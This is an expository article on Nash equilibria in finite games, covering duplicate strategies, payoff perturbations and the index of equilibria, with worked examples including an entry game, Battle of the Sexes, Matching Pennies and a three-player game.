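# Isolated Nash equilibria in finite games, and how small payoff changes select one of many equivalent strategy profiles

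## Equilibria, duplicate strategies and payoff changes: the basic definitions

Game theory studies situations in which the result of one person's choice depends on what other people choose. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one. Many games have several, and some have infinitely many, which form segments, surfaces and more complicated shapes.

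Whether an equilibrium is isolated or belongs to such a continuum depends partly on how the game is written down. Listing the same strategy under two names can turn an isolated equilibrium into a line segment of equilibria. A small payoff change can then reduce the segment to a single point, and which point remains depends on the change.

### Finite games and their equilibria

A finite game consists of finitely many players, a finite set of pure strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of pure strategies. A two-player game can be written as a table, like the one below from Nachbar's *Game Theory Basics I* (2023). A firm decides whether to enter a market, and the incumbent monopolist decides whether to acquiesce or fight. The entrant picks the row and receives the first number in each cell, while the incumbent picks the column and receives the second.

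| | Acquiesce (A) | Fight (F) |
|---|---|---|
| Enter (I) | 15, 15 | −1, −1 |
| Stay out (O) | 0, 35 | 0, 35 |

A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's pure strategies. A profile consists of one strategy, pure or mixed, for each player. It is completely mixed if every player gives each of their pure strategies positive probability. Players randomise independently and judge profiles by their expected payoffs.

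A best reply is a strategy that gives a player the highest possible payoff against the other players' strategies. Suppose the incumbent acquiesces with probability q. Entering then earns 15q − (1 − q) = 16q − 1, and staying out earns 0. So entering is the only best reply when q is above 1/16, staying out is the only best reply when q is below 1/16, and any mixture of the two is a best reply when q = 1/16. Suppose the entrant enters with probability p. Acquiescing then earns the incumbent 16p more than fighting, so it is the only best reply when p is above 0, and the incumbent is indifferent when p = 0.

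A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best reply to the others. In this game, if p is positive, the incumbent must acquiesce for sure, so the entrant must enter for sure, which gives the equilibrium (I, A). If p is zero, any q from 0 to 1/16 gives an equilibrium, because staying out is then a best reply for the entrant. These equilibria rest on a threat to fight, which does not lower the incumbent's payoff because nobody enters.

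The equilibria therefore form two separate pieces, a point and a segment. A component is a maximal connected piece of the set of equilibria. An equilibrium is isolated if some neighbourhood of it contains no other equilibrium, and so it forms a component by itself. The equilibrium (I, A) is isolated, but those on the segment are not, because every neighbourhood of each contains others.

(I, A) is also strict, meaning that each player's strategy is the only best reply to the other's. The entrant would get 0 instead of 15 by deviating, and the incumbent would get −1 instead of 15. Strict equilibria are always isolated, but an isolated equilibrium need not be strict. In another of Nachbar's games, both players get 1 if both choose A and 0 otherwise. This game has exactly two equilibria, (A, A) and (B, B), and both are isolated. But (B, B) is not strict, because a player who switches to A loses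 nothing.

An inferior reply to an equilibrium is a strategy that earns strictly less than a best reply against it. An equilibrium is quasi-strict if every unused pure strategy is an inferior reply, which is a weaker condition than strictness. The equilibria on the entry game's segment are quasi-strict when 0 < q < 1/16, but not at either endpoint. At q = 1/16 the entrant does not enter but would do equally well by entering, and at q = 0 the incumbent never acquiesces but would do equally well by acquiescing.

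### Why there are only finitely many components

An infinite set of equilibria could in principle break into infinitely many pieces, as the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on do. It cannot happen in a finite game, and the reason is algebraic. Datta, in *Finding All Nash Equilibria of a Finite Game Using Polynomial Algebra*, writes the equilibrium condition as a system of polynomial equations. Each pure strategy gets a slack variable, the amount by which it falls short of the best available payoff. A profile is an equilibrium exactly when three things hold for every player:

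- the payoff of a pure strategy plus its slack is the same for all of that player's pure strategies;
- the probability of each pure strategy times its slack is zero, so a player uses only strategies with no shortfall;
- the probabilities sum to 1, and no probability or slack is negative.

In the entry game, the first condition for the entrant is 16q − 1 + v = w, where v is the slack of entering and w is the slack of staying out. The second condition is that pv = 0 and (1 − p)w = 0. Expected payoffs are polynomials in the probabilities, so every equation is polynomial for any number of players.

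A set defined by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities is called semialgebraic, and a standard theorem of real algebraic geometry says that such a set has finitely many connected components. In the simplest case, a nonzero polynomial in one variable has finitely many roots, so it cannot vanish at all of the points 1, 1/2, 1/3, and so on. *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* (Kohlberg and Mertens, 1986), on which much of the later theory builds, gives the result for the set of Nash equilibria as Proposition 1.

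The components of an equilibrium set are finite in number but need not be simple. Datta also proved, in *Universality of Nash Equilibria*, that every real algebraic variety (the solution set of some system of polynomial equations) is isomorphic to the set of completely mixed equilibria of some three-player game. Such sets can therefore be circles, spheres or far more complicated shapes.

A property is generic if it holds for all payoffs outside a closed set of lower dimension. Nachbar cites Robert Wilson's 1971 result that for most payoffs, in roughly this sense, the number of equilibria is finite and odd. But exceptions are common in applications. The entry game is one because of the tie in its bottom row, which arises because the incumbent's plan never comes into play if the entrant moves first and stays out. Games with sequential moves routinely produce such ties, and duplicate strategies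 always do.

### What a duplicate does

A duplicate strategy is an added pure strategy that gives all players the same payoffs as an existing pure or mixed strategy, whatever the other players do. The Prisoner's Dilemma, here with Nachbar's payoffs, is a simple test case. Each player can cooperate (C) or defect (D). Defecting is better for each player whatever the other does, so (D, D) is the only equilibrium, and it is strict. The test adds a second copy of D to player 1's strategies.

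| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| D | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |
| D′ | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 2 still defects. Player 1 may play D, D′ or any mixture of the two, since all earn 1. The isolated equilibrium has become a segment of equilibria from (D, D) to (D′, D), and no equilibrium of the new game is isolated, even though nothing of substance has changed for either player.

A mixed strategy can also be duplicated, by adding a pure strategy with the same payoffs. In the entry game, let M be a new pure strategy for the incumbent that copies the mixture "acquiesce with probability 1/16, fight with probability 15/16". Against entry, M gives both firms 0. Against staying out, the payoffs are 0 and 35, as they are for the incumbent's other strategies. The incumbent's mixed strategies now form a triangle with corners A, F and M instead of a line segment. The segment of equilibria becomes a smaller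 triangle, whose corners are F, M and the mixture that M copies. *O'Neill's Theorem for Games* (Govindan, Laraki and Pahl, 2023) gives an example with one more dimension, in which a player with three pure strategies gains a copy of their equal mixture, and the triangle of mixed strategies becomes a tetrahedron.

To define equivalence, Govindan and Wilson reverse the operation in *Characterization of Hyperstability*, deleting redundant pure strategies from a game until none remain. The resulting reduced form is unique apart from the names of the strategies. Two games are equivalent if they have the same reduced form. Two profiles are equivalent if replacing each duplicate with the strategy it copies turns them into the same profile. All points on the Prisoner's Dilemma segment are equivalent, and any one of them can represent them all.

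In the entry game, acquiescing and fighting give identical payoffs if the entrant stays out, but not if it enters. Neither strategy therefore duplicates the other, and profiles on the segment with different values of q are not equivalent. A continuum of equilibria may thus consist of equivalent profiles or of non-equivalent profiles whose payoffs happen to tie.

Kohlberg and Mertens thought that duplicate strategies should not affect what counts as a solution, and they made this invariance one of three conditions that seemed to them necessary for an equilibrium to be self-enforcing. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996) give the argument in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*. A player who can randomise already has every mixed strategy available, so listing one of them as a separate pure strategy adds no option and changes no incentive. Hillas and Kohlberg apply this argument only to which behaviour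 is self-enforcing, and do not claim that relabelling has no effect on the strategies people will actually play. Requiring invariance has a drawback, because some familiar solution concepts for games with sequential moves depend on strategies that the reduced form removes.

### Small changes of payoffs

A payoff perturbation changes each payoff in the table by at most a small amount ε. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the duplicate strategy D′, adding ε to player 1's payoffs from D gives D a strictly higher payoff than D′ or C, whatever player 2 does. Player 2 still defects, so (D, D) is the only equilibrium. Adding ε to the payoffs from D′ instead leaves (D′, D) as the only equilibrium. This works for every positive ε. Nachbar gives a smaller example with one row and two columns, which are identical except that the column player receives an extra ε for choosing the first.

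A perturbation can thus destroy many equilibria at once, but if it is small enough, every equilibrium of the changed game lies close to an equilibrium of the original. If a profile is not an equilibrium, some player has a strictly better strategy, and that strategy stays strictly better under small changes in both the payoffs and the profile.

An equilibrium or component is payoff-robust (many authors write "essential") if every sufficiently small payoff perturbation has an equilibrium near it. No single point of the Prisoner's Dilemma segment is payoff-robust, since the bonus for D removes every point except (D, D), and the bonus for D′ removes (D, D). The segment as a whole is payoff-robust, because the perturbed game has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem, and for small perturbations that equilibrium must lie near the segment, which contains all equilibria of the original game. A component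 is hyperstable, in Kohlberg and Mertens's term, if it is payoff-robust in every equivalent game.

A small payoff change can eliminate the whole segment of equilibria in the entry game. If the incumbent gets ε extra for acquiescing when the entrant stays out, acquiescing is strictly better in both rows, and (I, A) is the only equilibrium left. An isolated equilibrium can also disappear in this way. In the game where both players get 1 at (A, A) and 0 elsewhere, (B, B) is an isolated equilibrium. If each player gets ε extra for choosing A when the other chooses B, A is strictly better in all cases, and (B, B) is no longer an equilibrium.

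### The index, a signed count

The entry game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with a duplicate strategy each have a segment of equilibria, but only one of the two segments withstands small payoff changes. The index distinguishes the two segments.

The idea is easiest to see for a continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself. A fixed point is a place where the graph meets the diagonal. A crossing counts as +1 if the graph passes from above the diagonal to below it, and −1 if it passes from below to above. The graph cannot start below the diagonal or end above it, so if it meets the diagonal only at clean crossings inside the interval, the total is +1. A point where the graph touches the diagonal from above without crossing contributes 0, because raising the graph slightly removes the fixed point, while lowering it slightly produces two crossings of opposite sign. If the graph runs along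 the diagonal for a stretch, that stretch contributes the sum of the signs of the crossings that appear there after a small change to the graph.

Nash's 1951 proof uses a continuous map from strategy profiles to strategy profiles whose fixed points are exactly the equilibria. The same signed count, in more dimensions, assigns an integer, called the index, to each component of the set of equilibria. According to Govindan and Wilson, the index does not depend on the choice of map. An equilibrium is called regular if it is isolated and moves smoothly with the payoffs, which a nonzero Jacobian determinant guarantees. A regular equilibrium has index +1 or −1. Generic games have only regular equilibria.

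Pahl (2026), in *Index and Robustness of Mixed Equilibria*, proves that every integer is the index of some isolated completely mixed equilibrium of a three-player game. In two-player games, the index of such an equilibrium must be +1 or −1.

A handful of properties do most of the work in practice. Apart from the first two, which it uses as simple facts, Pahl and Pimienta's *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive-Form Games* (2024) states them formally:

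- Over all components of a game, the indices sum to +1.
- A strict equilibrium has index +1.
- Nearby games keep the local total. Draw a neighbourhood around a component so that no other equilibrium lies in it or on its border. After any sufficiently small payoff perturbation, the indices of the equilibria inside still add up to the index of the component.
- Duplicates change nothing. The equivalent component in an equivalent game has the same index.
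- Inferior replies change nothing. Adding or deleting a pure strategy that is an inferior reply to every profile in a component leaves the index of that component as it was, although an added strategy may bring new equilibria elsewhere.

These facts give the indices in the examples without calculating determinants. In the entry game, (I, A) is strict and has index +1, so the segment must have index 0. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, (D, D) has index +1, and so does the segment that replaces it after the duplication. In the game with payoffs of 1 at (A, A) and 0 elsewhere, (A, A) has index +1, so (B, B) has index 0. One perturbation of that game, discussed earlier, removes (B, B). Another, which pays both players ε at (B, B), makes (B, B) strict with index +1 and produces a mixed equilibrium nearby. Since the indices of all the equilibria must still sum to +1, the mixed equilibrium has index −1,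 and the indices of it and (B, B) sum to 0, the index (B, B) had before the perturbation.

By the third property, if a component has a nonzero index, the indices of the equilibria near it in a perturbed game have a nonzero sum, so there must be at least one such equilibrium. A component with nonzero index is therefore payoff-robust, and because adding duplicate strategies doesn't change the index, it is also hyperstable. However, some components with index zero are payoff-robust too.

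The local total belongs to one particular profile only if some neighbourhood of that profile contains no other equilibrium, and adding a single duplicate strategy is enough to break this condition. This raises the questions of which theorems about an equilibrium require it to be isolated, and which would also hold for the component containing it.

The other question is which profiles a small payoff change can single out, and how many duplicates this takes. For continuous maps in general, Govindan and colleagues point to a theorem of Barrett O'Neill, which implies that for any fixed point in a component, some nearby map has that point as its only fixed point in the neighbourhood. Payoff changes are much more limited. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with one extra copy, a bonus can single out D or D′, but no small payoff change can make an even split between them the only equilibrium. Player 2 still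 defects, and against a fixed strategy player 1's payoff is linear in the split, so a unique best reply must be pure. Giving player 2 a duplicate as well would remove this obstacle.

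## Battle of the Sexes: three isolated equilibria and their index

In Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend an evening together but prefer different outings. The version below is the first example in *On Sustainable Equilibria* (Govindan, Laraki and Pahl, 2020). All three of its equilibria are isolated, and they stay where they are or move only slightly when payoffs change a little, so the index is easy to calculate.

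| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Let p be the probability that player 1 plays top, and q the probability that player 2 plays left. Player 1 earns 3q from top and 2(1 − q) from bottom, so the advantage of top over bottom is 5q − 2. Player 2 earns 2p from left and 3(1 − p) from right, so the advantage of left over right is 5p − 3.

Both (top, left) and (bottom, right) are strict equilibria, since a player who deviates from either gets 0 instead of 2 or 3. The other two cells are not equilibria. Player 1 mixes only if q = 2/5, so player 2 must be mixing too, which requires p = 3/5. The only other equilibrium is therefore p = 3/5 and q = 2/5. Each player earns 6/5 there, less than at either strict equilibrium. Each player's probabilities depend only on the other player's payoffs, because they must make the other player indifferent.

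### Regularity

Suppose that player 1 receives a bonus δ for playing top, whatever player 2 does. The advantage of top becomes 5q − 2 + δ, while player 2's payoffs do not change. The two strict equilibria stay the same, but the mixed equilibrium now has p = 3/5 and q = 2/5 − δ/5. With δ = 0.1, for example, q falls from 0.40 to 0.38.

The implicit function theorem explains why the mixed equilibrium moves smoothly. The equilibrium solves two equations in p and q, 5q − 2 + δ = 0 and 5p − 3 = 0. The Jacobian matrix, which lists the partial derivatives of these equations with respect to p and q, has rows (0, 5) and (5, 0) and determinant −25. Because the determinant is not zero, every sufficiently small change to the payoffs, including a change to several at once, leaves exactly one solution near the old one, and that solution depends smoothly on the payoffs.

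The same test works in any finite game. It uses only the strategies played at the equilibrium and the equations that set each player's payoffs from those strategies equal. The equilibrium is regular if the Jacobian determinant of these equations is nonzero and every unused strategy is an inferior reply. The second condition keeps the unused strategies unused after a small payoff change. A strict equilibrium is always regular, since its unused strategies are inferior replies and there are no probabilities to solve for. An isolated equilibrium need not be regular. For example, in the game that pays both players 1 at (A, A) and 0 elsewhere, (B, B) is isolated but not regular, because A is an unused best reply.

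Regularity guarantees stability only under small payoff changes. As δ grows, q falls to 0 at δ = 2. Player 1 is then indifferent if player 2 plays right for sure, so every profile with q = 0 and p between 0 and 3/5 is an equilibrium. This segment connects (bottom, right) to the point the mixed equilibrium has reached. If δ rises above 2, the segment disappears and only (top, left) remains. If δ is instead a penalty, the mixed equilibrium and (top, left) merge into a segment at δ = −3, and below −3 only (bottom, right) remains.

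### Calculating the index from the Jacobian

The calculation needs a map whose fixed points are the equilibria. A simple one shifts each player's probabilities slightly toward the better strategy. For a small positive number s, it sends p to p + s(5q − 2) and q to q + s(5p − 3), replacing any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0. A player's probability stays the same only if the player is indifferent or already plays the better strategy with probability 1, so the fixed points are exactly the equilibria.

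McLennan (2016) states the general rule in *The Index +1 Principle*. The index of a regular fixed point of a smooth map f is the sign of the determinant of I − Df, where I is the identity matrix and Df is the matrix of partial derivatives of f. In one dimension this is the sign of 1 − f′, which agrees with the earlier rule for crossings of the diagonal.

Near the mixed equilibrium, the map cuts nothing off, and I − Df is the Jacobian of the indifference equations multiplied by −s. Multiplying a two-by-two matrix by −s multiplies its determinant by s², so I − Df has determinant −25s² and the index is −1. With an odd number of unknown probabilities, the factor −s would reverse the sign of the Jacobian determinant. Near (top, left), both players do clearly better with their current strategy than with the other one. The map pushes both probabilities past 1 and cuts them back to 1, so it is constant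 there. Its derivatives are zero, I − Df is the identity matrix, and the index is +1. The same reasoning gives +1 for (bottom, right). The three indices sum to 1 + 1 − 1 = +1.

Matching Pennies also has a mixed equilibrium, but its index has the opposite sign. Two players each show heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they do not. In the only equilibrium, both play heads with probability 1/2. The advantage of heads is 4q − 2 for player 1 and 2 − 4p for player 2, so the Jacobian has rows (0, 4) and (−4, 0). Its determinant is +16 and the index is +1, as it must be when a game has only one equilibrium.

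The two signs reflect different incentives. In Battle of the Sexes, if player 1 plays top slightly more often than at the mixed equilibrium, player 2 has a reason to play left more often, which strengthens player 1's reason to play top. In Matching Pennies, player 1 gains from matching player 2 and player 2 gains from not matching, so their adjustments cycle. McLennan argues that an isolated equilibrium with index −1 should not be expected to persist in practice. The argument relies on a 2003 theorem by Demichelis and Ritzberger, which says that an isolated equilibrium has index +1 if it is stable under some process that rests only at equilibria and never moves players towards lower payoffs. The converse is false. In Matching Pennies, the adjustment map above spirals away from the equilibrium, since each step multiplies the distance from it by √(1 + 16s²) until the map starts cutting off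 values.

The signs also explain the merger at δ = 2. The mixed equilibrium has index −1 and (bottom, right) has index +1, so the segment they merge into has index 0, and a slightly larger bonus can remove it. This could not happen if both equilibria had index +1.

### Shapley's formula and the paths between equilibria

For two players, Lloyd Shapley gave a formula in 1974 that uses the payoff tables directly. At a regular equilibrium both players use the same number of pure strategies, k, since the Jacobian determinant would otherwise be zero. Let A and B be the k-by-k tables of player 1's and player 2's payoffs from the strategies in use. If both players' equilibrium payoffs are positive, then

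index = (−1)^(k+1) × sign(det A × det B).

Adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs can make them positive without changing any best reply. For a strict equilibrium, k = 1 and A and B are single positive numbers, so the index is +1. At the mixed equilibrium of Battle of the Sexes, k = 2 and both determinants are 6, so the index is −1. In Matching Pennies, adding 2 to every payoff gives A the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), and B the rows (1, 3) and (3, 1). Their determinants are 8 and −8, so the index is +1.

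*Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the formula that doesn't require payoffs to be positive. It replaces each determinant with that of a larger table, which has an extra column of −1s, an extra row of 1s and a 0 in the corner. (For player 2 it uses the transposed table.) In Battle of the Sexes both new determinants equal 5. Multiplying their product by the sign (−1)^(k+1) gives −25, the same value as the Jacobian determinant. The sign is needed because player 1's indifference equations contain only player 2's probabilities, and player 2's contain only player 1's. The nonzero entries of the Jacobian therefore lie in two blocks off its diagonal, and the number of row exchanges needed to move them onto the diagonal has the same parity as k + 1.

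In a larger example, two players choose among three options, and both get 1 if they choose the same one and 0 otherwise. Each nonempty set of options has one equilibrium, in which both players mix evenly over that set. A and B are identity matrices at every equilibrium, so the index is (−1)^(k+1), where k is the number of options in the set. The three pure equilibria have index +1, the three that mix over two options have −1, and the one that mixes over all three has +1. The sum is 3 − 3 + 1 = +1.

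Shapley found the index by studying the Lemke–Howson algorithm, a 1964 method for finding an equilibrium of a two-player game. At an equilibrium, every pure strategy is either unused or a best reply. The algorithm drops this requirement for one strategy. In a generic game, the points that satisfy it for all the other strategies form paths and closed loops. The ends of the paths are the equilibria and one artificial starting point, where all the "probabilities" are zero.

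In Battle of the Sexes, dropping the requirement for top gives two paths. The first runs from the artificial point to (top, left). The second starts at (bottom, right), raises p from 0 to 3/5 while q stays at 0, then raises q from 0 to 2/5, reaching the mixed equilibrium. Along the second path, player 1 uses top although it is not a best reply, and a bonus δ for top would make up the difference. The profiles on this path are the same ones that are equilibria as δ rises from 0 to 2 and falls back to 0.

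von Stengel (2021), in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*, uses determinants to show that each path has a direction and that its two ends have opposite index. The artificial point counts as −1. The equilibrium at the other end of its path must then have index +1, and all other equilibria form pairs whose indices cancel. This proves that the indices sum to +1 in generic two-player games.

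The direction of the paths also affects how hard an equilibrium is to compute. In a PPAD search problem, we know where one path in an enormous directed graph starts and must find any other end of a path. PPADS problems are the same, except that the answer must be an end where a path finishes. Finding any equilibrium of a two-player game is among the hardest problems in PPAD. Kontogiannis and colleagues proved that finding one of index +1 in a generic game is among the hardest in PPADS. PPADS contains PPAD, but no proof of the reverse is known, so requiring index +1 may make the task harder.

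### Why most games have a finite, odd number of equilibria

If every equilibrium of a game is regular, the game has finitely many, because each is isolated and the set of equilibria is closed and bounded. Each has index +1 or −1. The indices sum to +1, so there is one more equilibrium of index +1 than of index −1, and the total is odd. Such a game with m strict equilibria therefore has at least m − 1 others of index −1. *Computing equilibria in games with three or more players* (Turocy, 2016) gives a game with three players and two strategies each that has nine equilibria, the most isolated equilibria possible for a game of that size. Small payoff changes preserve all nine. If they are regular, five have index +1 and four have index −1.

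Wilson proved in 1971, before Shapley introduced the index, that this holds for almost all finite games. The proof extends Lemke and Howson's path argument to more than two players. Wilson relaxes one equilibrium requirement, follows the resulting curves and pairs off their ends.

In 1973 Harsanyi, in *Oddness of the Number of Equilibrium Points*, gave a proof that uses a different family of curves. It replaces each player's payoff with 1 − w times the original payoff plus w times the sum of the logarithms of the player's own probabilities. At w = 1 only the logarithms remain, and in the unique equilibrium every player gives equal probability to each of their pure strategies. For any positive w, a probability of zero would give a payoff of minus infinity, so every equilibrium is completely mixed and solves a system of polynomial equations.

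As w varies, the solutions typically form algebraic curves. A curve cannot stop in the middle of the space of profiles or leave through the sides, where some probability is zero, so its ends must lie either at the even mixture at w = 1 or at equilibria of the original game at w = 0. If the original game's equilibria are all regular and quasi-strict, exactly one curve leaves each of them. One equilibrium is connected to the even mixture and the rest are connected in pairs, so the number of equilibria is odd. This number is finite because an algebraic set has finitely many branches.

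Battle of the Sexes shows that these pairs depend on the curves used. The game stays the same if we swap the two players, top with right, and bottom with left. This symmetry exchanges the two strict equilibria but leaves the even mixture and the mixed equilibrium unchanged. The curve from the even mixture must have the same symmetry, so it stays on the line q = 1 − p and ends at the mixed equilibrium. A second curve connects the two strict equilibria and crosses the first. A small bonus for top breaks the symmetry and separates the curves. The even mixture is then connected to (top, left), and the mixed equilibrium to (bottom, right), as on the Lemke–Howson paths.

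Harsanyi still had to show that almost all games satisfy the two conditions. If an equilibrium is not quasi-strict, the tie adds an equation that the payoffs must satisfy, so the games with such an equilibrium form a set of lower dimension. For regularity, Harsanyi fixed which strategies are in use, let the equilibrium probabilities and most of the payoffs vary freely, and solved the indifference equations for the remaining payoffs, one for each equation. This gives a smooth map into the space of games from a space of the same dimension, and irregular equilibria occur where its Jacobian determinant is zero. By Sard's theorem, the games that the map assigns to such points form a set of measure zero. Both sets of exceptional games are also closed.

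Bich and Fixary (2024), in *Oddness of the number of Nash equilibria*, prove a similar theorem for large classes of polynomial payoff functions, so the result does not depend on payoffs being averages over pure strategies. They apply their theorem to games on networks.

### The Kohlberg–Mertens structure theorem

Varying the bonus δ showed how equilibria change along one line in the space of games. In 1986, Kohlberg and Mertens studied the whole space through the equilibrium graph, the set of all pairs consisting of a game of a given size and one of its equilibria. They proved in their structure theorem that this graph is homeomorphic to the space of games, which means that a continuous one-to-one correspondence with a continuous inverse connects the two. The graph therefore has the same topology as Euclidean space, however many equilibria individual games have.

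The correspondence has an explicit formula. For each pure strategy s of player i, let aᵢ(s) be the average payoff from s over all combinations of the other players' pure strategies, and let D be the table of deviations from these averages. The averages and D together determine the game. Given a game and an equilibrium σ, the correspondence keeps D and replaces each aᵢ(s) with

zᵢ(s) = σᵢ(s) + uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ),

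the probability of s plus its expected payoff against the other players' equilibrium strategies.

Reversing the process starts with finding, for each player i, the number vᵢ for which the amounts by which the zᵢ(s) exceed vᵢ add up to 1. These amounts are the equilibrium probabilities. Subtracting them from zᵢ(s) gives the expected payoffs, which equal vᵢ for every strategy in use and are at most vᵢ for the others, so the profile is an equilibrium. Subtracting the part of the expected payoff that comes from D then gives the averages.

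In Battle of the Sexes, player 1's average payoffs are 3/2 for top and 1 for bottom. At the mixed equilibrium, z₁ is 6/5 + 3/5 = 9/5 for top and 6/5 + 2/5 = 8/5 for bottom. Here v₁ is 6/5, because subtracting it from these values gives player 1's equilibrium probabilities, 3/5 and 2/5. At the pure equilibria, z₁ is (4, 0) for (top, left) and (0, 3) for (bottom, right). The game's three equilibria therefore correspond to three different points in the space of games.

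The projection takes each point of the equilibrium graph to its game and drops the equilibrium. Combined with the correspondence, it gives a map from the space of games to itself that sends (D, z) to (D, a). The degree of this map counts the points it sends to a typical game, each as +1 if the map preserves orientation there and −1 if it reverses it. Each zᵢ(s) differs from aᵢ(s) by a probability plus an average of entries of D, so the difference is at most 1 plus the largest absolute value of any entry of D. Shrinking these differences continuously to zero turns the map into the identity, and the bound keeps the points sent to a given game from escaping to infinity on the way. The degree therefore doesn't change, so it equals the degree of the identity, which is +1.

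A regular equilibrium's index equals the sign it contributes to this count. Near each strict equilibrium in Battle of the Sexes, the probabilities are constant, so the map only shifts z by a constant and the sign is +1. Near the mixed equilibrium, let d₁ and d₂ be the differences between the two entries of z for players 1 and 2. The corresponding differences between the averages are −(5/2)d₂ and −(5/2)d₁. The determinant is −25/4, so the sign is −1.

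Above the line of games with bonus δ, the graph is a single S-shaped curve that shows the same count. It runs forward along (bottom, right) until δ = 2, back along the mixed equilibrium to δ = −3, and forward again along (top, left). Above every δ between −3 and 2, the curve passes forward twice and backward once, which gives a net count of one. Outside that range it passes forward once. For a component in a non-generic game, such as the segment at δ = 2, the degree is the sum of the signs of the nearby equilibria after a small generic payoff change.

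### Why different maps give the same index

The adjustment map above is one of many maps whose fixed points are the equilibria. Another is Nash's 1951 map, which raises the probability of each strategy that earns more than the player's current payoff, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In Battle of the Sexes, both maps raise p when 5q − 2 is positive and lower it when 5q − 2 is negative, though by different amounts. Every weighted average of the two maps therefore has the same three fixed points. Since these points stay the same as the weight shifts gradually from one map to the other, their indices cannot change.

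Wilson and Govindan (1997), in *Uniqueness of the index for Nash equilibria of two-player games*, showed that the choice of map doesn't affect the index in any two-player game, and that the index always agrees with Shapley's. Demichelis and Germano (2000), in *On the indices of zeros of Nash fields*, extended this to any number of players by proving that the index of a component always equals the local degree of the projection. The maps must be defined for all games of a given size and change continuously with the payoffs, and their fixed points must be exactly the equilibria in every game. A map defined for only one game could be altered to give the same three fixed points different indices with the same sum.

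The structure theorem suggests why continuity across games is enough. At a regular equilibrium, the index under such a map is the sign of the projection multiplied by an integer, which measures how the map's displacements wind around the equilibrium graph. This integer cannot jump along the graph, which is connected, so it is the same at every equilibrium of every game. In any one game, the indices and the signs of the projection each sum to +1, so the integer must be 1.

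Demichelis and Germano also applied the result to learning and evolution, where a rule specifies how players change their strategies over time. Essentially all such rules give the same indices, so many equilibria are unstable under all of them.

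## A three-player game whose isolated equilibrium can be removed

All three equilibria of Battle of the Sexes are regular and survive small payoff changes, but some isolated equilibria do not. In the game where both players get 1 at (A, A) and 0 elsewhere, a tiny bonus can remove (B, B), because each player has an unused strategy that is an equally good reply. An isolated equilibrium that is completely mixed, meaning that no strategy is unused, always survives small payoff changes in a two-player game but may not in a three-player game.

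An example by E. Solan and O. N. Solan appears in McLennan's 2018 book *Advanced Fixed Point Theory for Economics*, and Pahl uses the example to illustrate a new way of calculating the index. Each of three players chooses a or b. In the table below, each row gives the choices of players 1 and 2, and the last two columns give the payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 for each choice by player 3.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 plays a | Player 3 plays b |
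|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 1, 1, 1 | 3, −5, 0 |
| a | b | −5, 0, 3 | 1, 0, 0 |
| b | a | 0, 3, −5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| b | b | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

Strategy b always gives a payoff of 0. The payoffs from a use a circular order of the players, in which 2 follows 1, 3 follows 2, and 1 follows 3. A player who chooses a gets 1 if the other two choose the same strategy as each other. If the other two differ, the player gets 3 when the next player in the circle chose a, and −5 when the next player chose b.

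If every player plays a and b with probability 1/2 each, these four cases are equally likely, and the average payoff from a is (1 + 1 + 3 − 5)/4 = 0, the same as from b. Every player is indifferent between a and b, so the profile is an equilibrium.

### Why the equilibrium is isolated

Let players 1, 2 and 3 play a with probabilities 1/2 + z, 1/2 + x and 1/2 + y. Player 1's expected payoff from a is then

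(1/2 + x)(1/2 + y) + 3(1/2 + x)(1/2 − y) − 5(1/2 − x)(1/2 + y) + (1/2 − x)(1/2 − y) = 4(x − y + xy).

Since b pays 0, this is also the advantage of a over b. Moving one place around the circle gives 4(y − z + yz) for player 2 and 4(z − x + zx) for player 3. A completely mixed profile is therefore an equilibrium exactly when

x − y + xy = 0, y − z + yz = 0 and z − x + zx = 0.

The second equation gives y = z/(1 + z), and the third gives x = z/(1 − z). Substituting both into the first leaves

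z/(1 − z) − z/(1 + z) + z²/(1 − z²) = 3z²/(1 − z²) = 0.

The only solution is z = 0, which makes x and y zero too, so no other completely mixed profile is an equilibrium. Every profile close to a completely mixed one is also completely mixed, so the equilibrium is isolated.

The game has one other equilibrium, (a, a, a), which is strict because a player who deviates gets 0 instead of 1. In every other pure profile, someone gains by switching. If all three players use b, or only one does, a player using b faces two opponents who chose the same action and would earn 1 by switching to a. If only one player uses a, the player just before them in the circle would earn 3 by switching to a.

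No equilibrium has exactly one or two players mixing. A player whose opponents both play pure strategies earns 1, 3 or −5 from a and 0 from b, so is never indifferent and cannot be the only one mixing. Suppose two players mix. By symmetry, we can take the third to be player 1. If player 1 plays a, then z = 1/2, and player 3 is indifferent only if x = 1. If player 1 plays b, then z = −1/2, and player 2 is indifferent only if y = −1. Both are impossible because x and y lie between −1/2 and 1/2.

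### A bonus removes the equilibrium

Now give player 1 a bonus δ for playing a, whatever the others do. Player 1's indifference condition becomes 4(x − y + xy) + δ = 0, and the other two conditions stay the same. The same substitution gives

12z²/(1 − z²) = −δ.

The left side is never negative for z between −1/2 and 1/2, so if δ is positive, however small, the equation has no solution and the mixed equilibrium disappears. For small positive δ, (a, a, a) is the only equilibrium left.

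If δ is negative (a penalty), there are two solutions, z = ±√(|δ|/(12 + |δ|)). With a penalty of 0.12, players 1, 2 and 3 play a with probabilities of about 0.60, 0.61 and 0.59 at one equilibrium, and 0.40, 0.41 and 0.39 at the other. Making the penalty a hundred times smaller, 0.0012, reduces the shift in player 1's probability only tenfold, to 0.01. In Battle of the Sexes, by contrast, the mixed equilibrium moves in proportion to the bonus.

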